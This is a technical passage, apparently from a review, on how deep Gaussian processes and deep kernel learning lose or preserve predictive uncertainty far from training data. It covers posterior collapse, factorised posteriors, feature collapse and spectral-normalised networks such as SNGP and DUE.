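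| Lengthscale $l$, in units of $s_1$ | Non-parametric variance at the midpoint | Average over a far input's draws | Variance of the learned function over the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 4.24 ($l^2 = 2c^2$) | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

With a short lengthscale, a far input gets nearly the full prior variance. At the lengthscale in the proposition, its non-parametric variance is only 0.09, compared with 0.04 for a training input whose hidden value lies one $s_1$ beyond an inducing point. Most of the uncertainty in that row comes from the learned function, which rises from $-1$ to $1$ across the gap.

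The arrangement is plausible, but it requires the first layer to map its training inputs three prior standard deviations from zero, which adds at least 4.5 to the KL divergence for each cluster. Making a few hundred training points easier to classify could offset this increase. If the classes are only one $s_1$ either side of zero and the lengthscale is also $s_1$, the average non-parametric variance for an input far from the training data drops to 0.22.

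### How many inducing points, and where

More inducing points usually fit the data better. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues connect small numbers of them with posterior collapse, in which training leaves $q(u)$ at the prior and treats the data as noise. If few training inputs have an inducing point nearby, the entries of the covariance matrix between the training inputs and the inducing points are close to zero. The best $S$ is then close to the prior covariance and the best $m$ is close to zero. The best noise variance is the average squared error of the fit plus the average predictive variance at the training inputs. Variance that the inducing points do not remove therefore raises the noise estimate, which pulls $m$ and $S$ further toward the prior.

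In a fully collapsed model with unit signal variance and standardised targets, the next noise estimate is 2, twice the variance of the data. The predictive variance equals the prior variance everywhere, so it is no higher far from the training data than at a training input. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues also saw collapse in a ten-layer model with a PCA mean function when they combined few inducing points with a large initial variance in the inner layers.

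They distinguish this problem from the one Popescu and colleagues found. Adding inducing points seems to ease one problem and worsen the other, because it makes posterior collapse less likely but drives the non-parametric variance in hidden layers to zero. The non-parametric variance that remains with few points carries little information about distance, so preserving it seems a poor reason to use fewer points.

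Inducing points in the first layer usually start at the k-means cluster centres of the training inputs. Later layers reuse these locations, projecting them with PCA if the layer's input has fewer dimensions than the data, or padding them with zeros if it has more. This suits layers with identity or PCA mean functions, whose hidden values start close to the inputs or their projections. In a layer with a zero mean function, the usual starting values put every hidden value near zero, while the next layer's inducing points are spread over the whole range of the data.

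A common starting value for $S$ is $10^{-5}$ times the identity matrix, which makes the model almost certain of its function's value at every inducing point before it has seen any data. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues plot untrained two-layer models with 5, 7 and 20 inducing points, and with 20 the variance is close to zero across the range of the data. This low variance comes from the initialisation, so training has to increase it wherever the data do not support it. The KL term helps, since it penalises a covariance far smaller than the prior's.

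The inducing point locations move during training. Older methods either picked data points by heuristics or optimised the locations under a modified GP prior. The variational objective allows the locations to be optimised without changing the prior. According to *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026), this objective, with the best $m$ and $S$ substituted in, automatically regularises the inducing points and avoids overfitting.

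*Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes* (Bui, Ashman and Turner, 2025) reduces the harm done by having too few inducing points. The standard method assumes that, given $u$, the function values at the training inputs vary as they would under the prior. Bui and colleagues let them vary less by multiplying the non-parametric variance $a$ at each training input by $\sigma_n^2/(a+\sigma_n^2)$. For the lone training input half a lengthscale from its inducing point, this reduces the variance from 0.22 to about 0.01. The penalty in the objective also drops, from $a/(2\sigma_n^2) = 11$ to $\tfrac12\log(1+a/\sigma_n^2) = 1.6$.

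In their tests on regression, classification and latent variable models, the method matched or beat the standard one with the same amount of computation. The correction fades to zero far from the data, so a single GP still returns to its prior variance there. Calculating the correction at new inputs takes a lot of computation, and Bui and colleagues found that leaving it out did not hurt predictions.

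Popescu and colleagues point out that samples from a wide Gaussian layer concentrate on a thin spherical shell whose surface grows with the width, so wider layers need more inducing points to cover it. Suppose the hidden values and the inducing points are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and the lengthscale is 1 in every dimension. A single inducing point then removes on average 45% of the prior variance at a far input's hidden value when the width is 1, 1.8% when it is 5 and 0.03% when it is 10. Popescu and colleagues treat this smaller reduction as a difficulty, since the inducing points must also cover the training inputs. However, it helps the model recognise far inputs, though a longer lengthscale in the wider layer would weaken this benefit.

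In *SIKA-GP*, Zhao, Tuo and Tian (2026) avoid choosing inducing-point locations by fixing a dense, evenly spaced grid on the interval from 0 to 1. They use the Laplace kernel, $\exp(-\theta|x-x'|)$, for which only a few basis functions are non-zero at any input. With 1,025 inducing points per input dimension, a prediction needs only 12 in each. Stacking these layers extends the method to deep GPs.

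Zhao and colleagues keep only the part of the function that the inducing points determine, so their model lacks the non-parametric variance. Inside the grid, the missing part is small, at most 0.8% of the prior variance with $\theta = 1$ and 65 points. Beyond the edge of the grid, the part they keep fades with distance, and at a distance of 1 its prior variance is only 14% of the full value. Without further steps, the model would become more certain the farther an input lay outside the grid, whereas a GP should become less certain.

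Zhao and colleagues suggest a scaling function that maps every input into the interval, so the uncertainty at a far input depends on that function. A function that squashes large values will place all far inputs near the edge of the grid, next to the outermost training inputs, where the variance may be low.

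## What the approximate posterior over several layers leaves out

Inducing points approximate the function within one layer. A deep GP also needs an approximation for how the layers depend on each other, and the usual choice treats them as independent. This makes training fast, but it removes almost all the uncertainty about what each hidden layer computes near the data. Training can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the layers at their priors and explaining the observations as noise, which makes the uncertainty the same at every input.

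### Doubly stochastic variational inference

Salimbeni and Deisenroth's method from 2017 is one of the most popular ways to train a deep GP. Each layer $\ell$ has its own inducing points, and the function values there, $u_\ell$, get a Gaussian approximate posterior with mean $m_\ell$ and covariance $S_\ell$. The posterior over all layers is the product

$$q(u_1,\dots,u_L) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathcal{N}(u_\ell \mid m_\ell, S_\ell)$$

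so information about one layer's function gives no information about another's. The GPs within a layer are independent too.

Because of the product form, each $u_\ell$ drops out of the calculation exactly, as in a single sparse GP. Given an input $h$ to layer $\ell$, the output is Gaussian with a mean $\mu_\ell(h)$ and a variance $v_\ell(h)$ that has the usual parametric and non-parametric parts. A training step then runs as follows:

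1. Pick a random batch of training inputs.
2. For each input $x_i$, draw a standard Gaussian number $\varepsilon$ and compute the hidden value $h_1 = \mu_1(x_i) + \sqrt{v_1(x_i)}\,\varepsilon$.
3. Feed $h_1$ into the second layer, draw $h_2$ in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
4. Use the last layer's mean and variance to estimate the objective below, and change all the parameters in the direction that raises it.

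$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathcal{N}(y_i \mid f_L(x_i), \sigma_n^2)\big] - \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big[q(u_\ell)\,\|\,p(u_\ell)\big]$$

Here $f_L(x_i)$ is the output of the final layer at $x_i$. The method is called "doubly stochastic" because it randomly samples both the batch and the hidden values. Each term of the first sum involves only one training input, so the method can sample each input's path through the layers separately. Computation time therefore grows linearly with the number of training inputs. One draw per input is usually enough for training.

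Salimbeni and Deisenroth's method carries uncertainty about a hidden value forward because it draws $h_2$ given $h_1$. Damianou and Lawrence's original 2013 method instead used a joint Gaussian for the hidden functions. Salimbeni and Deisenroth observed that this earlier method tended to underestimate the variance, but their own still omits the dependence between the functions in different layers.

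### Why independent layers lose their uncertainty

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues illustrate the problem using a three-layer model in which each layer computes either $x$ or $-x$. Suppose the data are noiseless and follow $y = x$. Of the eight compositions, the four with either no sign change or exactly two fit the data. If all eight are equally likely under the prior, the exact posterior gives each of these four a probability of 1/4.

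In this posterior, each layer on its own is equally likely to be $x$ or $-x$, but any two layers determine the third. A factorised posterior cannot express this dependence. If each layer changed the sign independently with probability 1/2, half of the sampled compositions would predict $-x$. A factorised posterior always fits the data only if it fixes every layer.

Factorising the posterior across layers lowers the variational objective. The log probability of the data is $\log\tfrac12 = -0.69$, which a posterior that couples the layers reaches, while a factorised posterior that fixes every layer reaches only $\log\tfrac18 = -2.08$. If the data are noisy, independent sign changes are better than fixing every layer only when the sum of $x_i^2/\sigma_n^2$ over the observations is below about 2, where the data are barely enough to tell $x$ from $-x$. For a single observation at $x=1$ with a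 noise standard deviation of 0.1, the sum is 100.

The same thing happens with GP layers. A hidden value with variance $V$ adds about $V\mu_2'^2$ to the output variance, where $\mu_2'$ is the next layer's slope. The output variance must be zero at a noiseless observation, so $V$ must also be zero unless the next layer is flat there.

A small calculation shows how far training will shrink $V$. Suppose there are $n$ observations at one input, the first layer has prior variance $s_1^2$ and an inducing point there, and the next layer is a fixed line with slope $\beta$. The terms of the objective that involve $V$ are

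$$-\frac{n\beta^2 V}{2\sigma_n^2} + \frac12\log V - \frac{V}{2s_1^2}, \qquad \text{with a maximum at} \quad V = \left(\frac{1}{s_1^2} + \frac{n\beta^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)^{-1}$$

With $s_1 = \beta = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.01, the best $V$ is 0.0099 for one observation and 0.001 for ten. As the noise variance goes to zero, $V$ shrinks in proportion to it. The exact posterior need not narrow in this way, because the second layer's function can change to compensate for a change in the first.

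Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues saw the effect when they fitted a two-layer model with a squared exponential and a periodic kernel ten times to observations between $-1$ and $1$. With the factorised posterior, the variance at $x=0$ averaged $2\times10^{-6}$ in the first layer and $10^{-4}$ in the second.

Their argument relies on a linear approximation at a single training input, noiseless data, inducing points that cover the hidden values, and a next layer that is not nearly constant. With noisy data, independent layers can keep some variance, but Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues interpret this variance as observation noise spread over the layers, not as uncertainty about which composition is right.

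The result also concerns the hidden layers, not the final prediction, which should be certain at a noiseless observation anyway. The loss matters most directly when a hidden layer has a meaning of its own. In one of their examples, the first layer stretches or compresses time in a heartbeat recording, and the second gives the shape of the signal. Many pairs of stretching and shape explain the recording equally well. The factorised posterior concentrated on nearly a single pair, whereas a coupled posterior covered a wide range of pairs.

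### What remains far from the data

A collapsed layer has low variance only near its inducing points. Far from them, its variance returns to the prior value whatever $S$ is, so with a zero mean function the hidden value of a distant input is still drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, s_1^2)$.

The approximation affects the far prediction through the later layers, because the model keeps one second-layer function where the exact posterior would average over several. For example, suppose a model fits the data with some first layer and a second layer that has learned $\sin(h)$. Since $\sin(h) = \cos(h - \pi/2)$, shifting all the training inputs' hidden values down by $\pi/2$ and replacing the sine with a cosine gives exactly the same fit. At a far input, however, the hidden value is a draw from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ in both cases, and the predictions differ:

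| Second layer | Mean at a far input | Variance at a far input |
|---|---|---|
| $\sin(h)$ | 0 | 0.43 |
| $\cos(h)$ | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.30 | 0.41 |

A model whose posterior gave both compositions equal weight would predict the mixture. A factorised posterior covers only one composition, and which one probably depends on where training started, so its predictive variance far from the training data could be close to the mixture's or only half as large.

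Some of the lost uncertainty has no effect on predictions at far inputs. For example, changing the sign of every hidden value and mirroring the second layer's function leaves the fit unchanged. Because $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ is symmetric, the prediction at a far input doesn't change either.

### Posteriors that couple the layers

The most direct remedy is a single Gaussian over the inducing values of all layers, with a covariance that includes terms between layers. Consider two layers of width 1 at a training input. Let the hidden value have variance $V$, let the second layer's function have variance $v_2$ and slope $\mu_2'$, and let $C$ be the covariance between the hidden value and the second layer's function. To first order, the output variance is

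$$v_2 + V\mu_2'^2 + 2C\mu_2'$$

With $V = v_2 = 0.04$ and a slope of 1, independent layers give an output variance of 0.08. With $C = -0.04$, the output variance is 0 even though both layers remain uncertain, because whenever the hidden value is too high, the second layer's function is too low by the same amount.

At a far input, $C$ is zero, because it depends on the covariance between that input and the first layer's inducing points. Nothing then cancels the second layer's variance of 0.04. Coupling can therefore raise the variance at far inputs without raising it at training inputs. This may partly explain why *Beyond the Mean-Field* (Lindinger, Reeb and colleagues, 2020) found higher variances with a coupled posterior than with a factorised one at every distance from the data.

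The computation needed to couple the layers depends on how the method handles the inducing values. Sampling them jointly for all layers is the simplest approach and takes on the order of $L^3M^3$ operations for $L$ layers of width 1 with $M$ inducing points each. It also nests one random estimate inside another, which makes training noisier. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues avoid the sampling by letting each layer's inducing values depend directly only on those of the neighbouring layers. In their two-layer test, a joint Gaussian raised the first layer's variance at $x=0$ from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-5}$.

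Lindinger and colleagues proved that the inducing values can be integrated out exactly when their approximate posterior is Gaussian, whatever its covariance. Each hidden value is then Gaussian given the values sampled in all earlier layers. Its mean shifts in proportion to how far those samples fell from their means, so one layer can compensate for another. On a dataset about concrete, training converged faster with the exact formula than with sampled inducing values.

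Full coupling reached a higher objective than the factorised posterior on a range of benchmark datasets, but standard optimisers often got stuck in local optima. Natural gradients, which adjust each step to the geometry of the approximate posterior, solved this but made training even longer. Lindinger and colleagues then found that the covariances that had become large were mostly between GPs at the same position in different hidden layers, and between every hidden GP and the output. Keeping only those gives a covariance matrix with a pattern of stripes and an arrow.

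The costs below are for three layers, with five GPs in each hidden layer, one in the output layer and 128 inducing points:

| Posterior | Non-zero covariance entries | Time per training step, relative to factorised |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 180,000 | 1 |
| Stripes and arrow | 510,000 | about 2 |
| Fully coupled | 2,000,000 | about 6 |

The stripes partly reflect the PCA mean functions in these models, which pass each hidden dimension to the same position in the next layer. With zero mean functions, different covariances could be important.

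Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also propose a scheme that keeps independent distributions but applies them to different quantities. Only the first layer has its own inducing inputs, and the values they take after each layer serve as the inducing locations of the next. The scheme samples each layer's values independently, and these samples determine each layer's function, which must map the previous values to the next ones. In the example with $x$ and $-x$, it would sample the values after the first and second layers, and the third layer would then map the second set to the data, so every sampled composition would fit.

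In a two-layer test, this scheme gave variances at $x=0$ of 0.002 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second, about 1,100 and 450 times those of the factorised posterior. The objective also rose from 13.4 to 36.3, so the extra uncertainty brought the approximation closer to the exact posterior. The computation grows from order $LnM^2$ to $LnM^3$, a factor of 100 with 100 inducing points.

Ober and Aitchison's global inducing points (2021) also pass a single set of inducing inputs through all the layers. The distribution of each layer's values combines the GP prior, evaluated at the values sampled in the previous layer, with learned pseudo-observations. This makes the layers dependent without a covariance matrix across them. Each new sample changes the inducing locations in every layer after the first, so the method must factorise an $M \times M$ matrix per layer for each sample.

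All these methods use Gaussian distributions. Havasi, Hernández-Lobato and Murillo-Fuentes dropped that assumption in 2018 with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples the inducing values in all layers by simulating motion under gradients of the log posterior, each estimated from a batch of data. The samples can have any dependence between layers and can cover several quite different compositions.

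The sampler converges slowly and unreliably. One sample of the inducing values affects every prediction in a batch, so its noise does not average out. Lindinger and colleagues ran the sampler on a model with one layer, for which the best distribution over the inducing values is known to be Gaussian. The samples were not Gaussian, which suggests that the sampler had not converged. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues had hoped to use the method as a reference for the true marginal likelihood but found the existing implementation very unstable.

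Sauer, Gramacy and Higdon's fully Bayesian deep GP is designed for computer experiments, where each data point is one run of a computationally intensive simulator. It samples the kernel settings and the hidden values at all $n$ training inputs, without inducing points, and averages the predictions over thousands of samples. It samples the hidden values by elliptical slice sampling, which mixes the current values with a fresh draw from the prior and accepts the mixture if it fits the outputs well enough.

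Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling keeps all the dependence between layers and the uncertainty about lengthscales that most methods ignore. Each step factorises $n \times n$ matrices, where $n$ is the number of simulator runs, and takes time of order $n^3$. This is practical for a few hundred runs but not for tens of thousands. A later version conditions each value on a small number of others, so the time grows roughly linearly with $n$.

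### When training explains the data as noise

Posterior collapse differs from the collapse that Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues describe, in which $S$ shrinks towards zero. In posterior collapse, $S$ goes to the prior covariance and $m$ to zero, so the KL divergence vanishes and the noise variance rises until it accounts for all the variation in the targets. Too few inducing points make posterior collapse more likely, but Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues attribute it mainly to combining zero mean functions with the usual starting values.

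Training normally starts with $m = 0$ in every layer, which with a zero mean function puts every hidden value near 0. The output layer then receives the same input for every observation but different targets, so from its point of view the targets vary for no reason. The best $m$ for a single sparse GP shows what follows:

$$m = \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\, S K_{uu}^{-1} K_{uf}\, y$$

$K_{uf}$ holds the covariances between the inducing points and the layer's inputs. If every input is 0, all its columns are the same, and $K_{uf}\,y$ is that column times the sum of the targets. Standardised targets sum to zero, so the best $m$ is exactly zero whatever the noise variance. As long as $m$ is zero in the output layer, that layer's mean does not depend on the hidden value, so separating the inputs in the first layer does not reduce the errors.

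With a PCA mean function, the hidden values start close to the inputs or their projections. The output layer's variance is then almost zero at its inducing points, while its mean $m$ there is still zero. In the step-function example of Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues, the target near one inducing point is about 1.2, so the model's prediction there is wrong but has almost no variance. Training can improve the fit there mainly by moving $m$, which leads it away from collapse.

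They think this is why PCA mean functions help, and not, as Salimbeni and Deisenroth argued, because zero-mean layers map many inputs to the same value. They point out that the mean function matters even in two-layer models, where that problem should be mild, and that Damianou and Lawrence had trained a zero-mean model with five layers. Their explanation might also apply to Tong and Choi's zero-mean models, which classified handwritten digits no better than chance. However, a classifier has no noise variance to raise, and constraining the lengthscales improved those models considerably.

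Other starting values also affect whether a model collapses. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues trained zero-mean models with 2, 3 or 5 layers and 5, 20 or 100 inducing points. When $S$ started at $10^{-5}$ times the identity matrix in every layer, the models with 5 inducing points collapsed at depths 3 and 5, and the model with 20 collapsed at depth 5. When $S$ in the output layer started at the identity, four of the nine models collapsed, including one with 100 inducing points. None of the corresponding models with PCA mean functions collapsed. Reducing the initial signal variance from 1 to 0.1 prevented the near-collapse of the ten-layer PCA model with 20 inducing points.

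Starting with a tiny $S$ thus protects against posterior collapse, but training must then add any uncertainty the hidden layers need. The argument of Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suggests that training will add very little if the posterior is factorised and there is little noise.

The way a program represents $u$ also affects the risk of collapse. The whitened form is $u = Lv$ (plus the mean function, if there is one), where $LL^\top = K_{uu}$ and $v$ has a standard Gaussian prior. Training adjusts the distribution of $v$, so the KL divergence does not depend on the kernel settings or the inducing locations. Without whitening, it depends on both, and training is less stable, which can make the model collapse. A 2024 workshop paper by the same group had already reported that whitening makes training more stable.

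Even a PCA mean function may not help in the non-whitened form that GPyTorch and GPJax use. In this form, $m$ is the function value, not its deviation from the mean function, so initializing $m$ to 0 makes the layer's output 0 at every inducing point. With many inducing points, the output is close to 0 throughout the data.

A collapsed model has the same variance at every input, so the variance does not indicate how far an input is from the training data. Training can reduce the signal variance to zero, as it did in several runs on a small yacht dataset. The function is then a constant with no variance, and all the uncertainty is noise, with a variance of about 1 for standardised targets.

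Such a model predicts the overall distribution of the targets for every input. If that distribution is roughly Gaussian, about 95% of ordinary test outputs will fall inside the model's 95% intervals, so a calibration check would not reveal the failure. A KL divergence near zero together with a noise variance near the variance of the targets is a better warning sign.

### Starting values that prevent posterior collapse

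Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues keep the zero mean function and change only the starting value of $m$. In each hidden layer, they set $m$ so that the layer's output at every inducing point equals that point's location, or its PCA projection if the layer is narrower. Near the data, the layer then starts as approximately the identity. A second variant also places the inducing points at training inputs and initializes the output layer to the observed targets at those inputs.

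They compared these options on the step function, using five layers and 100 inducing points. The table shows the root-mean-square error, which would be about 1 for a model that always predicts the average:

| Hidden layers | Whitened | Not whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Zero mean, usual start | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| PCA mean | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| Zero mean, new start in hidden layers | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| Zero mean, new start in all layers | 0.006 | 0.017 |

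They then trained models with two to five layers on eight UCI datasets, each with 20 random splits into training and test data. Without whitening, the usual start led to collapse at depth 5 in 13 of the 20 splits on Boston house prices and 6 of 20 on power-plant data, and at depth 4 in all 20 splits on the yacht data. With whitening, it led to collapse only on the yacht data at depth 5, in 7 of 20 splits. Both versions of the new start avoided all of these failures.

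In a milder form of the problem, the model attributes too much of the variation to noise without collapsing. On a robot arm dataset, the whitened five-layer model had a test log-likelihood of 1.352 with the usual initialization and 1.38 with the new initialization in the hidden layers. The difference is small but consistent across splits.

On most of the datasets, the models performed about equally well. The whitened PCA models had the best average rank on test log-likelihood over the eight datasets (2.07 out of 4), followed by the new initialization in all layers (2.27), the new initialization in hidden layers only (2.75) and the usual initialization (2.91). Initializing the output layer at the targets also made the initial KL divergence very large, and this variant did worse than the simpler one on the power-plant and energy data. The new initialization seems to prevent collapse reliably,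 but there is little evidence that it improves a model that was already training well.

These tests used ordinary test data. For inputs far from the training data, the new initialisation is probably a worse choice than a PCA mean function, because it makes a hidden layer resemble the identity only near the inducing points. Farther away, the layer returns to its zero mean, so a far input's hidden value again falls among those of the training inputs. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues argue that the prior should reflect modelling assumptions and not be chosen to make optimisation easier. By that standard, wanting far inputs to stay far away in hidden space is a good reason to keep the identity mean function.

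## Designs that try to keep far inputs far in hidden space

In a deep GP, an identity mean function keeps far inputs away from the training data in hidden space. Many practitioners replace the hidden layers with a neural network because networks find useful features in images and other high-dimensional data. To preserve distance without the identity mean, they usually limit how much the network can shrink or stretch the gap between two inputs. Popescu and colleagues kept the deep GP and changed its kernel to compare the uncertainty of two hidden values as well as their positions.

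### Deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning puts a GP on top of a deterministic neural network. The network $g$ turns each input into a feature vector, and the covariance between two inputs is $k(g(x), g(x'))$, where $k$ is the GP's kernel. Training chooses the network's weights and the kernel settings together by maximising the marginal likelihood, or a variational lower bound on it.

The network maps each input to a single feature vector, so the predictive variance comes only from the GP at that vector and lacks the part that a deep GP gets from the spread of possible hidden values. If the network maps an input far from the training data to the same features as a training input, the GP gives both the same prediction and variance.

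### Why training pulls features together

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, traced a weakness to the marginal likelihood. Its logarithm is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\log|K+\sigma_n^2 I| \;-\; \tfrac12\, y^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y$$

The first term is a complexity penalty and the second measures the fit. They proved that if the signal variance can be trained freely, the second term equals $-n/2$ at the optimum, whatever features the network produces. In their experiments on a toy problem with 200 points, the second term settled near $-100$. They conclude that training improves the objective mainly by shrinking the determinant in the first term, which a flexible network can do by giving the training inputs similar features.

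van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, go further. A matrix with two identical rows has a determinant of zero, so they argue that the marginal likelihood grows without bound if the network can map inputs arbitrarily close together and the noise variance goes to zero.

The inventors of the name "deep kernel learning" disagree. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, point out that the best signal variance itself depends on the kernel and the targets. Let $\hat K$ be the kernel matrix divided by the signal variance, and $\rho_n$ the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. Substituting the best signal variance gives

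$$-\frac n2\log\Big(\frac1n\, y^\top(\hat K+\rho_n I)^{-1}y\Big) - \frac12\log|\hat K+\rho_n I|$$

and the first term still measures the fit. Without it, they note, every GP with an RBF kernel would choose an enormous lengthscale.

An example with two noiseless training inputs, whose function values have correlation $\rho$, shows when each side is right. If the targets are equal, the expression becomes $\tfrac12\log\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$ plus a constant. If they are equal in size but opposite in sign, the logarithmic term changes sign. The gain or loss is 2.6 at $\rho = 0.99$ and grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. Merging inputs therefore improves the training objective when their targets are the same and worsens it when their targets differ.

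Fewer inputs share a target in regression than in classification, but a flexible network can still order its features by target. Suppose the features are one-dimensional and proportional to the targets. As the lengthscale $l$ grows, the determinant term gains about $\tfrac12 n(n-1)\log l$ and the fit term loses only about $n\log l$, so the objective keeps rising when there are more than three points. For an ordinary GP with fixed inputs and irregular targets, the fit term loses about $n(n-1)\log l$, twice the gain. Wilson and colleagues' correction therefore explains why ordinary GPs avoid this problem, but it does not extend to GPs whose inputs a network can rearrange.

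The toy experiment of Ober and colleagues fits this account. The trained model's prior correlations between all inputs were close to 1, and runs with less correlation had a lower marginal likelihood.

The objective contains only training inputs, so far inputs collapse onto the training data in hidden space as a side effect. A network that compresses the training data into a few directions also discards whatever distinguished far inputs along the other directions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this with two classes drawn from two Gaussian clusters in the plane. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of the classes. The network loses information much as a PCA mean function does, except that the labels determine which directions it keeps.

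### Overfitting, and averaging over networks

Feature collapse in the training data also harms ordinary predictions. On the toy problem, Ober and colleagues combined a network with a GP and got a jagged fit that extrapolated wildly beyond the data, whereas a plain GP gave a smooth fit. The same network overfitted less when trained on squared error without a GP.

On larger problems, training on small random batches hides this weakness. When predicting people's ages from photographs, doubling the batch size from 100 to 200 raised the training objective from 1.03 to 1.43 per image, but the test log-likelihood fell from $-4.7$ to $-10.4$. The average error improved slightly, so the likelihood fell because the error bars got worse. On several regression datasets, training on the full dataset at every step also gave a better objective and worse test results. Wilson and colleagues reply that full-batch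 training regularly works well, and that good results depend on the architecture, the initialisation and whether the network was pretrained.

Ober and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the network's weights on the toy problem, then averaged over the sampled networks. This eliminated the overfitting and made the uncertainty beyond the data even larger than the plain GP's. Different sampled networks can map the same far input to different features, which restores the variance that a single deterministic network lacks.

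This sampler does not scale to image datasets, so the image experiments used one that needs less computation and adds noise to ordinary training steps. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model had a test log-likelihood of $-1.11$ and an ECE of 0.13, compared with $-1.89$ and 0.18 for a network sampled in the same way without a GP. These scores are from ordinary test images, so they are evidence about the size of the error bars only near the data.

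### Limiting how far a network can distort distance

A cheaper approach keeps a single network and constrains it. A function $g$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants $a$ and $b$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$a\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|g(x)-g(x')\| \;\le\; b\,\|x-x'\|$$

The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound makes the features change smoothly, which helps the GP to generalise.

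Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) and van Amersfoort and colleagues' deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) both pursue this with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual layer computes $h = x + r(x)$, like a deep GP layer with an identity mean function. Spectral normalisation finds the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch any vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a limit $c$. If $r$ consists of one such matrix followed by a ReLU, which never increases distances, it stretches distances by at most $c$. The triangle inequality then gives

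$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h-h'\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-x'\|$$

The bounds multiply from layer to layer. After four layers they are:

| Limit $c$ | Smallest possible ratio of output to input distance | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 5.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.000006 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 16 |

In their toy experiments, van Amersfoort and colleagues use four layers and a limit of 0.95. With these settings, the guarantee alone would allow the network to bring a far input 160,000 times closer to the training data. Trained networks stay far from this worst case, and in the two-cluster example the constrained network preserved the relative distances between points. The guarantee is too weak to explain this behaviour.

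On CIFAR-10, a limit below 1 reduced accuracy too much, so van Amersfoort and colleagues chose 3, the lowest value that reduced it only slightly. At any limit of 1 or more, the lower bound vanishes, because the layer can learn $r(x) = -x$ and map every input to zero. The constraint then only discourages distortion.

The constraint can also fail for convolutions larger than one pixel, because the usual method can underestimate their largest stretch. Batch normalisation, a rescaling step in most image networks, can stretch distances too. In trained residual networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that it did so by a factor of up to about 12. DUE limits this stretching, but SNGP does not.

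No constraint on the weights can preserve all distances when a layer reduces the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the last layer of DUE's network has 640 features. A linear map from 3,072 dimensions to 640 sends at least 2,432 independent directions to zero, and non-linear layers cannot keep all inputs distinct either. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that downsampling breaks the bi-Lipschitz property and that their uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct.

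The NeurIPS meta-review of the SNGP paper objected that even a perfect constraint would preserve distance between images in pixel space, which may be the wrong distance. Natural images fill only a small part of that space, and a distance that ignores this may not reflect how unfamiliar an image is. The meta-review also called the bounds very loose.

Other methods of proving separation have a similar problem. Lin, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes*, apply spectral normalisation to a flexible distribution over a compressed set of network weights. Their lemma shows that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated if one quantity is more than twice an approximation error. Their measurements, about 0.15 for the quantity and 0.03 for the error, satisfy this condition, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it in advance because the unfamiliar inputs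 are unknown during training.

### What the constraint achieves in experiments

van Amersfoort and colleagues compared models on "two moons", a small dataset with two interlocking crescents. Deep kernel learning with an ordinary feed-forward network was confident far from the crescents. DUE was confident on them and uncertain elsewhere, including in the gap between them.

For images, they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested whether they could use the uncertainty to pick out photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 test image, so 0.5 is chance.

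| Model | Network | AUC | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel learning, grid of inducing points | VGG, unconstrained | 0.498 | 93.6% |
| Same | Residual, constrained | 0.959 | 95.7% |
| Deep kernel learning, free inducing points | VGG, unconstrained | 0.876 | 93.7% |
| Same (this is DUE) | Residual, constrained | 0.958 | 95.6% |
| No GP | Residual, unconstrained | 0.932 | 96.2% |

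The model in the first row had 93.6% accuracy but was no better than chance at detecting house numbers. The constraint's effect is hard to isolate because the network's architecture changes along with it. An ordinary residual network without a GP already scores 0.932, and the constraint and the GP together add only about 0.03, so much of the improvement over the VGG models could come from the architecture.

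DUE also did better than SNGP, which scored 0.940. Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute this to how each model approximates the GP. SNGP uses a fixed number of random cosine functions, which turns the GP into a Bayesian linear regression. Once there is enough data to determine all the coefficients, the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ at every input, even far from the data, where $n$ is the number of training points. In a one-dimensional example with a gap in the data, SNGP's error bars in the gap were wide with 1,000 training points and almost invisible with a million. DUE uses inducing points, so its non-parametric variance stayed high in the gap at both sizes.

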